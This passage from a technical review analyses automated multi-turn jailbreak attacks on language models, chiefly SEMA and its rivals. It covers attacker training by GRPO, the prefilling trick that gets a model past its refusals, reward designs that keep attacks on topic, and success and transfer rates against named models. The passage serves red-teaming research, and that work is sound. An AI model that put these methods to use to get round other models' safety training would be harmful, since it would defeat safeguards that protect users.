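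On 200 HarmBench requests and 15 target models, with a limit of ten turns per conversation, Mastermind averaged 87%, X-Teaming 70%, Crescendo 37% and ActorAttack 31%. Against GPT-5, the hardest target, the figures were 60%, 44%, 28% and 16%. A separate test on GPT-5, with 50 of the requests, added the parts one at a time:

| Version | Success on 50 requests |
|---|---|
| Executor alone, reading each reply | 30% |
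| With planner | 46% |
| With planner and controller | 56% |
| With stored strategies as well | 66% |

The first two rows support the complaint about turn-by-turn writers, since both versions read the replies but only one has a plan. *PLAGUE*, which presents a rival attack, also tested Crescendo and found a lot of drift. With only 50 requests in the table's test, a ten-point gain is a difference of five requests, so the order of the smaller gains is uncertain. The gain from stored strategies is especially uncertain, because another test measured about 36% success without them, not 56%.

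The criticism of fixed plans has weaker support. All four versions read the replies before completing their plans, so the test doesn't measure how often a good script fails without feedback. The only other evidence is the comparison with ActorAttack, whose results vary widely between papers. Against GPT-4o on HarmBench requests, it scored 84.5% in Rahman and colleagues' table, 53% in Weng and colleagues' and 28% in Li, He and colleagues'. X-Teaming's result on Claude 3.7 Sonnet also varied, from 96.2% in its own paper to 52% in Li, He and colleagues'. The equal-budget tests in *MT-JailBench* are a better guide to which attack is stronger.

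### What has to happen before the next message

A closed-loop turn needs at least a call to the attacker, a call to the target model and a call to a judge. They have to run in that order, because the judge needs the reply and the attacker needs both the reply and the score before it can write again. Most of these systems add calls of their own:

| Attack | Model calls in a turn that goes well | After a bad reply |
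|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | attacker, target, refusal judge, main judge, checking judge | delete the message and write another |
| X-Teaming | attacker, target, verifier | criticise, rewrite and resend, up to four times |
| Chain of Attack | attacker, target twice, judge | rewrite the message or go back a turn |
| Foot-In-The-Door | target, refusal check | insert an easier message or ask for a revised reply |
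| Mastermind | executor, target, controller, judge | refine the message, or abandon the conversation and plan again |

Foot-In-The-Door doesn't need to call the attacker model when the target complies, because the next message is already written. Skipping these calls is the main saving in a hybrid attack, but it disappears on targets that refuse often.

The tester has to wait for replies only within a conversation. Crescendo's ten attempts are independent, as are X-Teaming's ten outlines, so a tester with enough computing power can run either set in parallel. Mastermind's attempts are harder to run in parallel because each new combination of strategies depends on how earlier ones scored. A later section compares the cost of these calls with that of a script.

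## SEMA: a model trained to write the whole conversation in advance

Most of the attacks in the last section use at least some of the target model's replies to choose what to send. In SEMA, which Feng and colleagues at the University of Rochester and Microsoft Research published in February 2026, a language model receives the request and writes all the messages to send, typically seven, before the conversation starts. A program then sends them in order, whatever the target model answers.

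In most earlier scripted attacks, the designers supplied the strategy, either as a fixed template or as detailed instructions to a general model. SEMA's attacker gets only a general instruction that the last message, read in context, should amount to the original request. It finds a strategy by trial and error, with no collection of known jailbreaks to copy.

### Why the attacker does without replies

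Feng and colleagues start from the argument described earlier, that a script writer searches only over messages. A more modest version, which doesn't depend on counting strategies, is that an attacker in a live conversation may by the fifth turn face a situation that rarely came up in training, while a script writer always starts with only a request.

Their other reasons are that scripts can be written in batches and that a script stays on topic even if the Mars chatbot digresses about asteroids. However, this keeps only the attacker's messages on topic. The digression stays in the chat, and the chatbot rereads it before answering every later message.

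Feng and colleagues didn't test these reasons directly by training the same attacker with and without access to replies. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) provides some evidence. In it, much of the same team built an attacker that does read replies. Before training it, they put an off-the-shelf model, Qwen2.5 7B, into live conversations with a target model. When a reply was close to success, with a score between 0.7 and 0.9 out of 1, the next reply scored lower 65.7% of the time and higher 23.1% of the time. They attributed this to the target model's safe redirections, which distracted the attacker and often led it to repeat one message almost unchanged.

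Some of that fall would happen anyway, because unusually good replies tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. There is also no comparable figure for scripts. Still, the problem was bad enough that the team wrote the new attacker's first training examples open-loop.

### Getting usable scripts out of a model

Training SEMA takes three models: the attacker, a training target that answers its scripts, and an evaluator that scores the results. In the main version, the attacker and the training target both start as Llama 3.1 8B, and GPT-4.1-mini is the evaluator. Feng and colleagues trained on 416 of the 520 requests in AdvBench and held out the other 104. The trained attacker did about as well on those as on the training requests, so it hadn't simply memorised scripts for particular requests.

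An untrained model is a poor starting point for reinforcement learning, which can only strengthen behaviour that the model already shows occasionally. Models with strong safety training often refuse to write attack messages, which leaves nothing to score. Models with weaker safety training comply, but often produce a list that a program can't split into separate messages. These problems would waste most of the training.

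The first stage of training, self-tuning, deals with both. Feng and colleagues supply the first few characters of the answer, a neutral piece of formatting, and let the model continue. A model that appears to have begun answering is much less likely to refuse. Other researchers had already described this trick, called prefilling, as a jailbreak in its own right. The team collected ten scripts per request this way, 4,160 in all, and fine-tuned the attacker on them to make it more likely to produce similar text.

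They kept every script, good or bad, so self-tuning teaches the attacker to write a well-formed script but almost nothing about which scripts work. Most don't work. In the SEMA-Auto experiments, Feng and colleagues used the same instructions and the same kind of opening with Qwen2.5 7B, and only 13% of the scripts got a successful reply from Llama 3.1 8B at any turn.

When Feng and colleagues skipped self-tuning, the first stage, with Llama 3.2 3B as the attacker, the model kept refusing and never learned to attack. They report this test for only one model, and an attacker that refuses less might learn without self-tuning.

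### Practising against a training target

The second stage is reinforcement learning. For each request:

1. The attacker writes a group of scripts, 28 in the main version.
2. A program runs each script as a real conversation with the training target.
3. The evaluator reads the original request and the last reply, and scores that reply. It ignores the earlier ones.
4. The training algorithm makes the better scripts in the group more likely and the worse ones less likely.

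The algorithm is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It judges each script against the others written for the same request. If script $i$ in a group of $G$ earns reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Suppose the attacker writes four scripts for the Mars case and they earn 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. The mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is also 0.3, so the advantages are about 1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and −1. GRPO then raises the probability of the first script's wording and lowers that of the others, with a limit on how far any one update can go. Comparing within a request allows for difficulty, since a reward of 0.3 may be excellent on a hard request and poor on an easy one.

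If all the scripts in a group earn the same reward, GRPO assigns each an advantage of zero and the attacker learns nothing from that request. Self-tuning has to come first because 28 refusals in a group would all earn the same reward.

GRPO also gives each script a single advantage, which applies to all its messages. If the fourth message contributed nothing to a script that worked, training still reinforces it along with the rest. *MJ* (2026) argues that existing trained attackers, including SEMA, rely on hand-crafted rewards or coarse training signals, and it proposes a finer way to assign credit.

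SEMA's full training method works much better than two simpler ways of learning from practice. Feng and colleagues compared average success rates on AdvBench across three target models. Fine-tuning the attacker only on its successful scripts gave 31.0%. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of one successful and one failed script, gave 23.3%. The full method, which uses GRPO, reached 80.1%. Both simpler methods went through three rounds of writing, scoring and training, while GRPO works with fresh scripts throughout and uses graded scores instead of a plain success or failure. The comparison doesn't show how much each of those two advantages contributed.

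SEMA is therefore open-loop only when it attacks. The main training run tested about 35,000 scripts on the training target, which at seven messages each would mean roughly 245,000 replies. The attacker received none of these replies, only one number for each conversation.

Those numbers still carry a lot of information about how the training target tends to reply. Its replies vary, so over many runs GRPO favours scripts that work after most of the likely ones. In the first section's invented example, the script had an overall success chance of 0.46, because its third message usually worked after a hedge but rarely after a firm reply. A vaguer third message that worked half the time after either reply would raise that chance to 0.50. Training would favour it, even though it is less likely to work after a hedge, the more common reply. Some of SEMA's published scripts are similarly all-purpose,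 and include thanks to the target model for answers that the attacker will never see.

The target model may still give a reply that the script wasn't written for. *Not All Turns Matter* accepts that SEMA reduces drift but objects that SEMA's plan can't adapt during the conversation.

The choice of training target also seems to matter. With Qwen2.5 3B as the attacker, average success on AdvBench rose from 67.5% to 79.0% when Feng and colleagues replaced the training target, Llama 3.2 3B, with Llama 3.1 8B, which has stronger safety training. They conclude that training against a more defensive model produces a better attacker. But they also increased the group size from 8 scripts to 28, so the attacker trained on three and a half times as many scripts per request, and the gain could come from either change.

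### A reward that checks the topic

The evaluator grades the last reply on three scales from 0 to 10, and the program divides each grade by 10. Alignment measures how well the reply addresses the original request. Risk measures how harmful or illegal its content is, and detail measures how thorough and specific it is. The reward is

$$R = \text{alignment} \times \frac{\text{risk} + \text{detail}}{2}$$

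Feng and colleagues give the evaluator several graded examples to follow. In one, the request asks how to do something illegal, and the reply explains at length why doing it would be unethical and what the law says. The grades are 1 for alignment, 1 for risk and 9 for detail, so the reward is 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.05. The last two columns below compare the full reward with what the same grades would earn if alignment were left out:

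| Last reply | Alignment | Risk | Detail | Full reward | Without alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the harmful instructions | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Discusses ethics and law instead | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Refuses and suggests something harmless | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.075 | 0.25 |

With the full reward, the ethics lecture scores slightly lower than the refusal, but without alignment it scores twice as high. Since GRPO compares scripts within a group, this difference matters most on hard requests. If 27 scripts get refusals and one gets a long lecture, that one has by far the highest advantage when alignment is left out, and the attacker learns to elicit lectures.

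Multiplying by alignment works better here than adding it. A plain average of the three grades would give the lecture 0.37, because its high grade for detail would make up for its being off topic. Multiplication also limits the effect of a mistake in the evaluator's guidance, where the written explanation for the lecture example gives its risk as 9 although the grade is 1. An evaluator that used the 9 would still give a reward of only 0.09.

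A script earns one more point if its messages form a properly numbered list. Once every script in a group earns this point, it has no effect on the advantages.

### What the attacker learns when the reward changes

Feng and colleagues tested changes to the reward on a smaller version of SEMA, with Qwen2.5 3B as the attacker and Llama 3.2 3B as the training target. They averaged success on AdvBench over three target models, using GPT-4o-mini as a stricter judge than the phrase list. With the full reward, the attacker succeeded on 67.5% of requests. Without the alignment term, a larger share of replies contained no refusal phrase, but fewer gave what the request asked for, and success fell to 50.4%.

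In a more extreme version, they rewarded the attacker whenever the last reply contained no refusal phrase. It learned to ask harmless questions, such as how to write an algorithm. The target models never refused, but the attack success rate was zero. In the Mars case, such an attacker could earn the full reward by asking about the weather.

These attackers drifted without reading any replies, so reading replies can't be the only cause of intent drift. A script written in advance can't be diverted by the target's replies, but it can pursue the wrong goal from the first message, and training will produce such scripts if the reward allows it. Much of SEMA's resistance to drift must therefore come from the alignment term rather than the open-loop design. An attacker that reads replies could also train on the same reward, as SEMA-Auto does.

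Scripts written by models without this training also drift from the original request. Feng and colleagues tested ActorAttack on OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-20B, with its optional revision step switched off so that every prompt was fixed in advance. It succeeded on 88.3% of AdvBench requests by the phrase list, but on only 6.5% by GPT-4o-mini's judgement. One script written for a request about committing a crime ended with a question about how a famous criminal's methods had influenced modern security.

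Even the full reward doesn't remove drift completely. With the smaller version of SEMA, 86.9% of last replies contained no refusal phrase, but GPT-4o-mini counted only 67.5% as successes. Some of that gap will be refusals that the phrase list misses and on-topic replies too vague to count, and the rest is probably drift.

A better evaluator helps a little. When Feng and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini with the larger GPT-5.1, average success rose from 67.5% to 70.3% on AdvBench and stayed about the same on HarmBench, going from 37.9% to 37.5%. Measured by a second judge, a trained classifier, success rose by about four to five points on both sets. The attacker doesn't seem to depend much on one evaluator's quirks, though such dependence is a danger when a model trains against another model's scores.

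### How many messages to allow

Feng and colleagues also trained versions of the attacker with limits of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10 messages, again with Qwen2.5 3B, and tested them against an untrained copy of the same model. Attacks succeeded more often as the limit rose to seven, then less often at ten.

They suggest that a 3B model may be too small to write good ten-message scripts reliably, which would leave GRPO with fewer good attempts to learn from. They also found that the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) followed the same pattern as success. The benefit may therefore come partly from the total length of the messages, regardless of how many there are.

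The explanation about model size is plausible but untested, since the researchers didn't repeat the experiment with a larger attacker. There is some reason to doubt it, because scores didn't rise steadily with size in their other results. With Llama 3.1 8B as the training target, Qwen attackers averaged 79.0% on AdvBench at 3B, 72.9% at 7B and 84.6% at 14B. Separate training runs also settle on different tactics, so some of the difference between seven messages and ten could be chance. Seven is the best limit for this small attacker and training set-up, but there is no strong reason to expect the same number elsewhere.

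More messages don't necessarily mean more variety either. One published script contains nearly the same request seven times, with little changed except the stated reason. In the SEMA-Auto paper, Feng and colleagues measured how much the messages within a conversation differ in meaning, on a scale where 0 means no difference. SEMA averaged about 0.22, while three trained attackers that read replies averaged between 0.25 and 0.36. Feng and colleagues attribute the narrow style of a single trained attacker to GRPO, which reinforces whatever already works.

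SEMA also tends to use every message it is allowed, even when an earlier reply has already provided what the request asked for. The reward doesn't discourage this, because the evaluator looks only at the last reply and doesn't penalize extra messages. But extra messages can make the attack fail. When the team scored every reply to SEMA's seven-message scripts across five target models, between 10.9% and 30.8% of the conversations with at least one success ended in failure, depending on the request set and the judge. Some of the early successes may be judging errors, but a model that writes the whole script in advance can't detect a real success and stop.

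Feng and colleagues listed this as a limitation of SEMA and proposed a version that reads the target model's replies and is penalized for unnecessary turns. This version was hard to train. In the SEMA-Auto experiments, the penalty partly worked with one attacker and failed with another, which ended up either always stopping or always continuing, regardless of the target model's replies. Feng and colleagues solved the problem by labelling every reply in training with the right decision and training the attacker to match the labels.

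## SEMA's results against reply-reading attacks, and on new targets

In the main tests of SEMA, Feng and colleagues gave each attack one attempt per request against three target models: Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-4o-mini judged the replies to the 520 AdvBench requests, and HarmBench's own classifier judged the replies to 159 HarmBench requests. On average, SEMA succeeded about twice as often as the next best multi-turn attack:

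| Attack | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| SEMA | 80.1% | 75.0% |
| Crescendo | 39.9% | 40.9% |
| X-Teaming | 36.0% | 37.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 21.1% | 23.5% |
| Chain of Attack | 11.7% | 16.4% |
| ActorAttack | 10.4% | 9.6% |

The closest rival overall was ADV-LLM, a trained attack that adds text to the request and sends it as a single message. Like SEMA, it doesn't read the target's replies. It averaged 46.2% on AdvBench and 55.1% on HarmBench.

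### What the judge does to the lead

Feng and colleagues also scored the AdvBench replies with three other judges, including Qwen3Guard, a safety filter that labels replies as safe, controversial or unsafe. The averages over the three target models are:

| Judge | SEMA | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase list | 98.9% | 90.3% | 83.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 98.7% | 83.8% | 78.2% |
| HarmBench classifier | 89.6% | 49.4% | 40.0% |
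| GPT-4o-mini | 80.1% | 39.9% | 36.0% |

The ranking is the same under every judge, but SEMA's lead over Crescendo grows from 9 points to 40 as the judge gets stricter. The stricter judges reject off-topic replies, which SEMA's training reward also penalizes.

The choice of judge also obscures how much harder the HarmBench requests are. SEMA was trained on most of the AdvBench requests and none from HarmBench. Its small drop from 80.1% on AdvBench to 75.0% on HarmBench is weak evidence that it copes well with new requests, because the two figures come from different judges. With GPT-4o-mini judging both sets, SEMA falls from 80.1% to 48.7% and Crescendo from 39.9% to 27.7%. Crescendo had no training to overfit, so at least part of SEMA's drop must come from the HarmBench requests being harder.

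The reasoning model GPT-oss-20B resisted the attacks better than the other targets. Feng and colleagues tested it with a SEMA attacker built on Qwen2.5 7B. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, SEMA succeeded on 36.0% of AdvBench requests, against 21.2% for Crescendo and 15.0% for X-Teaming. On HarmBench, SEMA and Crescendo tied at 15.1%. SEMA led there by 39.0% to 35.2%, a difference of six requests, when scored by the HarmBench classifier, but Crescendo led when scored by the phrase list. SEMA's lead therefore nearly disappears when both the target model and the requests are new to it.

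On this target, SEMA's success on AdvBench rose from 37.6% with one script per request to 76.3% with ten and 84.2% with 50. Feng and colleagues did not give Crescendo or X-Teaming repeated attempts, so it isn't clear whether either attack would have caught up with SEMA.

### Conversations replayed as scripts

In these tests, Crescendo and X-Teaming couldn't react to the replies that the judge scored. An appendix to the SEMA paper describes the procedure:

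1. Each reply-reading attack held a conversation with one fixed model. This was GPT-4o for X-Teaming and GPT-4.1-mini for the others.
2. Feng and colleagues extracted the attacker's messages from that conversation.
3. They sent those messages, in order, to each test model, which wrote new replies.
4. The judge scored the last of the new replies.

This setup was meant to run every attack through the same testing program, whether or not the attack reads replies, but it turns a closed-loop attack into a script before the test begins. In the Mars case, a follow-up question about the first chatbot's remark on telescopes makes little sense when sent to a second chatbot that never mentioned them.

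The same thing can happen when the test model is the one from the original conversation, because it samples new replies. Feng and colleagues point out that SEMA beat Crescendo by 83.3% to 48.5% even against GPT-4.1-mini, the model Crescendo had been talking to when it wrote its messages. This is a fair point about the quality of the messages, but Crescendo still couldn't respond to the new replies. It could also no longer backtrack, so any refusal stayed in the conversation.

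So the results compare two ways of producing scripts. The comparison would help a tester who wants to write messages once and send them to many models, but it gives little evidence about whether it helps to read replies during an attack.

ActorAttack, by contrast, ran without its optional revision step, so it didn't use any replies. Its severe drift on GPT-oss-20B, described earlier, therefore can't have come from reading them.

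SEMA also differs from the attacks it is compared with in that its attacker is trained, while they rely on instructions to general models. Training probably explains more of SEMA's lead than open-loop writing does. The two simpler training methods described earlier also produced open-loop attackers, but they did worse on AdvBench than both Crescendo and X-Teaming, even in replay.

### Why X-Teaming scored so much lower than in its own paper

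Rahman and colleagues reported 94.3% for X-Teaming against GPT-4o on HarmBench, but the SEMA paper reports 42.1%. One of the three reasons Feng and colleagues give for gaps like this is that their judges are stricter. Against GPT-4.1-mini on AdvBench, SEMA itself scored 96.0% with X-Teaming's judge but only about 80% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Another reason is that they allowed one attempt per request, whereas X-Teaming normally tries ten outlines.

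The third reason is that, as noted earlier, X-Teaming's own judge decides both when to stop and whether the attack succeeded. When Feng and colleagues ran the same judge again on the same replies, it scored 15.1% of the successes as failures.

Replay could easily be a fourth reason, though they don't list it. In an extra test, they replayed X-Teaming's last attempt instead of an ordinary one. If X-Teaming's own judge had recorded any success, the last attempt was a successful one. Against GPT-4o on HarmBench, this raised the score from 42.1% to 50.3%, so even messages chosen this way worked only about half the time when sent back to the same model. The stricter judge accounts for some of the shortfall, and replay probably does too, but the test doesn't separate their effects.

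In the SEMA-Auto paper, Feng and colleagues ran the reply-reading attacks live. On the same three target models, X-Teaming averaged 52.8% on AdvBench, up from 36.0% in replay, and Crescendo averaged 33.7%, down from 39.9%. SEMA stayed at about 80%, so its lead over both doesn't depend on the replay procedure.

It is harder to tell how much replay reduced X-Teaming's success rate, because several other things changed between the papers. X-Teaming's planner was GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, Crescendo's attacker was GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, and the target models could write longer replies. Such details can matter, as SEMA's success rate against GPT-4o on HarmBench was 76.7% in the first paper and 62.9% in the second, although it wrote scripts both times.

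### A version of SEMA that reads replies

None of the variants in the SEMA paper reads replies, so SEMA-Auto is the closest comparison. It trains against the same target model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the same reward for the last reply, but it reads each reply and decides whether to continue. Feng and colleagues compared the two on five target models:

| | SEMA | SEMA-Auto |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, average of five targets | 74.5% | 82.6% |
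| AdvBench, Llama 3.1 8B (training target) | 79.0% | 77.5% |
| AdvBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 54.8% | 76.0% |
| HarmBench, average of five targets | 67.4% | 82.2% |
| HarmBench, Llama 3.1 8B (training target) | 73.0% | 77.4% |
| HarmBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.4% | 66.7% |

The two attackers do about equally well on the model they were trained against, but SEMA-Auto does far better on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger and newer model. This fits the first section's argument that reading replies helps most when the target's replies differ from those the script was written for.

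Much of SEMA-Auto's gain, however, comes from stopping before it loses a success. These figures count only the last reply, so SEMA can lose an early success by continuing. If a success at any turn counts, SEMA's average on AdvBench rises to 88.6%, slightly above SEMA-Auto's 87.0%. On HarmBench, SEMA-Auto still leads by 88.8% to 83.8%, but its lead shrinks by about two thirds.

Counting every turn favours SEMA, because it always sends seven messages, while SEMA-Auto usually stops after three or four. Feng and colleagues therefore also compared only the first three turns, where SEMA-Auto led 85.1% to 82.2% on AdvBench and 86.2% to 75.3% on HarmBench. This comparison favours SEMA-Auto, because SEMA planned its scripts to finish at the seventh message. Better-chosen messages probably explain some of SEMA-Auto's lead on HarmBench, but there is little sign of that on AdvBench.

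Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading replies. SEMA-Auto was trained with Qwen2.5 7B as the attacker and GPT-4.1 as the evaluator, while SEMA used Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini. SEMA-Auto could also send up to ten messages in the tests. Its results do confirm that training matters a lot. The same Qwen attacker could already read replies and decide when to stop before reinforcement learning, but its average on AdvBench over four target models rose from 32.2% to 84.2% after it.

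### Sending successful scripts to another model

For each attack, Feng and colleagues reported a transfer rate, the share of its successful scripts that also worked on another model. The last two columns of the table show this rate multiplied by the attack's success rate on the first model, which is roughly the share of all AdvBench requests for which the same script worked on both models.

| First model → new model | SEMA, transfer rate | Crescendo, transfer rate | SEMA, share of all requests | Crescendo, share of all requests |
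|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B → Llama 3.1 8B | 85.1% | 55.1% | 68% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 3B → GPT-4.1-mini | 92.6% | 78.6% | 74% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B → GPT-4.1-mini | 91.1% | 77.0% | 70% | 27% |

Transfer rates look high partly because a script that has already worked once is more likely to be for an easy request. Suppose there are 50 easy requests and 50 hard ones, and two chatbots that are equally easy to attack. On either chatbot, a script works with probability 0.9 on an easy request and 0.1 on a hard one. Against the first chatbot, about 45 easy and 5 hard requests succeed, which is 50% of the total. If the tester sends those 50 scripts to the second chatbot, the expected number of successes is

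45 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1 = 41,

so the transfer rate is 82%. The scripts are no better than before. Filtering them has simply removed most of the hard requests.

A weaker attack can even get a higher transfer rate. If it never works on hard requests, it succeeds on 45 requests against the first chatbot, and 90% of those scripts are expected to work on the second. This effect probably helps Crescendo more than SEMA. Crescendo succeeded on only 36.0% of AdvBench requests against Qwen2.5 3B, presumably mostly the easier ones, while SEMA's 79.9% must include many harder ones. SEMA's higher transfer rate is therefore more impressive than it looks.

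The transfer rate can also be based on very few scripts. FlipAttack, which sends the request with its characters reversed, has a transfer rate of 33.3% from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1-mini. It had succeeded against Llama on only about six of the 520 AdvBench requests, so two scripts worked again on GPT-4.1-mini.

Another problem with treating these figures as results on new models is that each attack had already been run against one of the two receiving models. SEMA had trained against Llama 3.1 8B, and Crescendo had written its messages in conversation with GPT-4.1-mini. The widest gap, 85.1% to 55.1%, is on Llama, where SEMA had the advantage. On GPT-4.1-mini, where Crescendo had the advantage, the gap is about 14 points.

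X-Teaming's conversations had all been with GPT-4o, so both receiving models were new to it. Its rates, in the order of the table, were 37.6%, 66.3% and 67.5%. SEMA led by about 25 points on GPT-4.1-mini, which was new to both methods. This is good evidence that SEMA's scripts transfer better than replayed X-Teaming conversations.

SEMA's transfer rates on HarmBench were 78.0%, 88.6% and 87.6%, compared with 60.0%, 76.9% and 81.5% for Crescendo. Crescendo's 81.5% comes from only about 54 scripts, so the six-point gap there could easily be due to chance.

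### Training against stronger models

Scripts also carry over better when the attacker has trained against a stronger model. With Qwen2.5 3B as the attacker, replacing Llama 3.2 3B with Llama 3.1 8B as the training target raised average success by 11.5 points on AdvBench and by 18.7 points on HarmBench, from 54.5% to 73.2%. An attacker built on Llama 3.2 3B improved by about 15 points on AdvBench and 13 on HarmBench.

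The larger training groups mentioned earlier may account for part of these gains. The choice of test models may account for another part, because after the change the attacker was trained against Llama 3.1 8B, which is also one of the three models included in each average.

Feng and colleagues later provided much stronger evidence that the training target matters. They tested SEMA on recent models with stronger safety training, first after training only on Llama 3.1 8B and then after training directly against each model. GPT-4o-mini judged the AdvBench replies and the HarmBench classifier judged the HarmBench replies:

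| Target model | AdvBench, trained on Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench, trained on this target | HarmBench, trained on Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench, trained on this target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | 8.5% | 54.6% | 7.5% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.0% | 70.6% | 5.0% | 40.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.1% | 59.2% | 0.0% | 54.1% |

The high transfer rates in the earlier tests don't extend to these models. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the attacker trained on Llama did worse than a live run of Crescendo, which needs no training and succeeded on 14.5% of HarmBench requests.

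Reading replies didn't solve this problem. SEMA-Auto, trained only on Llama 3.1 8B, never exceeded 18.7% on these three models with either judge, and two other trained attackers that read replies, TROJail and TRACE, stayed below 20%. An attacker can adapt only with tactics it has learned, and it seems to learn few from practice against Llama 3.1 8B that work on models this resistant.

Training against the target itself is much more demanding than transfer. A training run as long as the original would take about 35,000 conversations with the target model, and its developer could notice them. An attacker with that much access does well even with fixed scripts. Against GPT-6 Astra, the hardest of the models Feng and colleagues tested this way, SEMA succeeded on 26.4% of HarmBench requests with one script each and on 67.9% with ten.

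## DialTree, TROJail and TRACE: attackers trained to respond turn by turn

SEMA learned by writing whole scripts, but other researchers have trained attackers in live conversation. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues introduced DialTree in October 2025, in *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*. Xiong, Li and colleagues followed in December with TROJail, in a paper of the same name, and *Not All Turns Matter* introduced TRACE in May 2026. All three attackers are trained with versions of GRPO, the algorithm used to train SEMA, and normally send at most five messages per conversation.

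| | DialTree | TROJail | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker model | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
| Training target | Llama 3.2 1B only | each of four test models in turn | each of three test models in turn |
| Average model calls | 2.79 to the target per attack | 6.54 to all models per attack | 3.16 to the target per training conversation |
| Average success | 81.5% on 12 models, one attempt | 86.2% on four models, up to three attempts | 85.0% on three models, one attempt |

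These success rates aren't comparable. TROJail and TRACE trained separately against each model they attacked, while DialTree trained against none of its 12 targets. DialTree used GPT-4o to judge whether attacks succeeded, while TROJail and TRACE used HarmBench's classifier both for this and for their training rewards. DialTree's figure of 2.79 calls excludes Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-oss-20B, the two models it succeeded against least often.

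### The credit problem

During training, the attacker's main reward depends on whether the whole conversation succeeded. Suppose the program in the Mars case asks how many moons there are, asks about telescopes, mentions a textbook with a different number and finally asks the chatbot to withdraw its answer. The chatbot withdraws it, perhaps entirely because of the textbook. As in SEMA's training, basic GRPO gives all four messages the same advantage, so it also encourages the question about telescopes, even if that question had no effect. If the chatbot had kept its answer, training would have discouraged all four messages, however useful the one about the textbook was.

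The problem is harder for an attacker that reads replies, because the best third message depends on the second reply.

Scoring each reply separately can undervalue a good early message, because the reply to it may be harmless. Xiong and colleagues make this objection to two earlier attackers, Siren and MTSA. In their tests, Siren and MTSA had average attack success rates of 47% and 67%, while plain GRPO with a reward for the final reply averaged 81%. The training algorithms also differed, so the reward may not explain the whole gap.

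*Not All Turns Matter* estimates how many messages get undeserved credit by replacing one earlier exchange with a note that a round is missing, then having the target model answer the last message again. In successful conversations, 47.1% of these removals turned success into failure and 52.9% made no difference. By this measure, about half of the earlier messages in a successful attack get undeserved credit. The true share may be lower, because if two messages do the same job, the attack can still succeed without either one, and the test counts both as unnecessary.

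*MJ* deals with part of the problem by crediting each message only with scores from its own turn onwards, so no message gets credit for an earlier success. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) begins with single-message attacks, where there is only one message to credit, and then moves on to conversations.

### DialTree: trying several messages at each turn

Guo and colleagues let the attacker try alternatives from the same point in a conversation. Training on one request goes like this:

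1. The attacker writes four alternative first messages, each after some reasoning that the target model doesn't see.
2. The training target answers them, which creates four conversations.
3. A safety classifier checks for success, and any successful conversation stops there.
4. The program discards conversations in which the attacker's message was malformed or off topic. If more than 32 remain, it keeps 32 at random.
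5. Each remaining conversation splits into four again, up to the fifth turn.

A conversation scores 1 if any reply succeeded and 0 otherwise. This is still one number per conversation, but it is more informative when conversations share a beginning. Suppose four conversations open with the same question about Mars. Two continue with the textbook and succeed, while the other two continue with telescopes and fail. GRPO gives each success an advantage of 1 and each failure −1. The opening question appears in all four, so its rewards and penalties cancel out, while the textbook message gets two rewards and the telescope message gets two penalties.

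The tree requires many replies from the training target. If no branch succeeds early or is discarded, one request takes 4 + 16 + 64 + 128 + 128 = 340 replies, while 32 separate five-message conversations would take 160. In the tests, DialTree wrote only one message per turn.

Guo and colleagues tested the method's parts on a smaller version, averaging success over three target models. The full method reached 76.2%. Without the tree, success fell to 66.3%, and without either the format or the topic check it fell to 51.2%. The checks, which keep bad conversations out of training, therefore mattered more than the tree, which explores alternatives. The tree's gain of about 10 points is also less certain, because when the team repeated the main training five times with different random seeds, success rates on individual closed models had standard deviations of 3 to 11 points.

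GRPO also assigned credit wrongly for formatting. DialTree's attacker has to label its reasoning and its message so that a program can separate them. When a conversation failed, GRPO penalised the labels along with the tactics, and the attacker gradually stopped writing the labels. Within 40 training steps, nearly every conversation contained a malformed turn and the reward had collapsed. Guo and colleagues fixed this by exempting the labels from penalties in failed conversations while still rewarding them in successful ones.

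### TROJail: extra rewards for intermediate turns

Xiong and colleagues kept the reward for the final reply and added two smaller rewards for the turns before it. They based the first on an experiment in which they inserted an extra message at the start or in the middle of each of 50 multi-turn attacks, then replayed the attacks against Llama 3.1 8B with the attacker's other messages unchanged. Moderately harmful insertions raised the average final reward, but the most harmful ones, which tended to provoke refusals, lowered it to well below the average without an insertion.

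The experiment replayed a fixed script, so the later messages couldn't respond to a refusal. A refusal may reduce an attack's success less when the attacker can rephrase. The effect of a refusal also depends on the target model. In *Not All Turns Matter*, attacks often recovered from an early refusal by Qwen2.5 7B but rarely from one by GPT-oss-20B.

The second reward comes from a comparison of successful and failed conversations, in which the replies grew steadily closer in meaning to the original request only in the successful ones. This is only a correlation, and a conversation going well for some other reason would show the same pattern.

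In general terms, the first reward gives a message credit for progress towards the request and nothing if the target model refuses. The second gives credit for replies that stay relevant, and counts later turns more heavily. If $h_k$ is the combined extra reward at turn $k$, standardised across all the conversations for that request, the advantage of message $t$ is

$$\hat{A}_t = \hat{A}^{\text{outcome}} + 0.1\sum_{k=t}^{T} h_k$$

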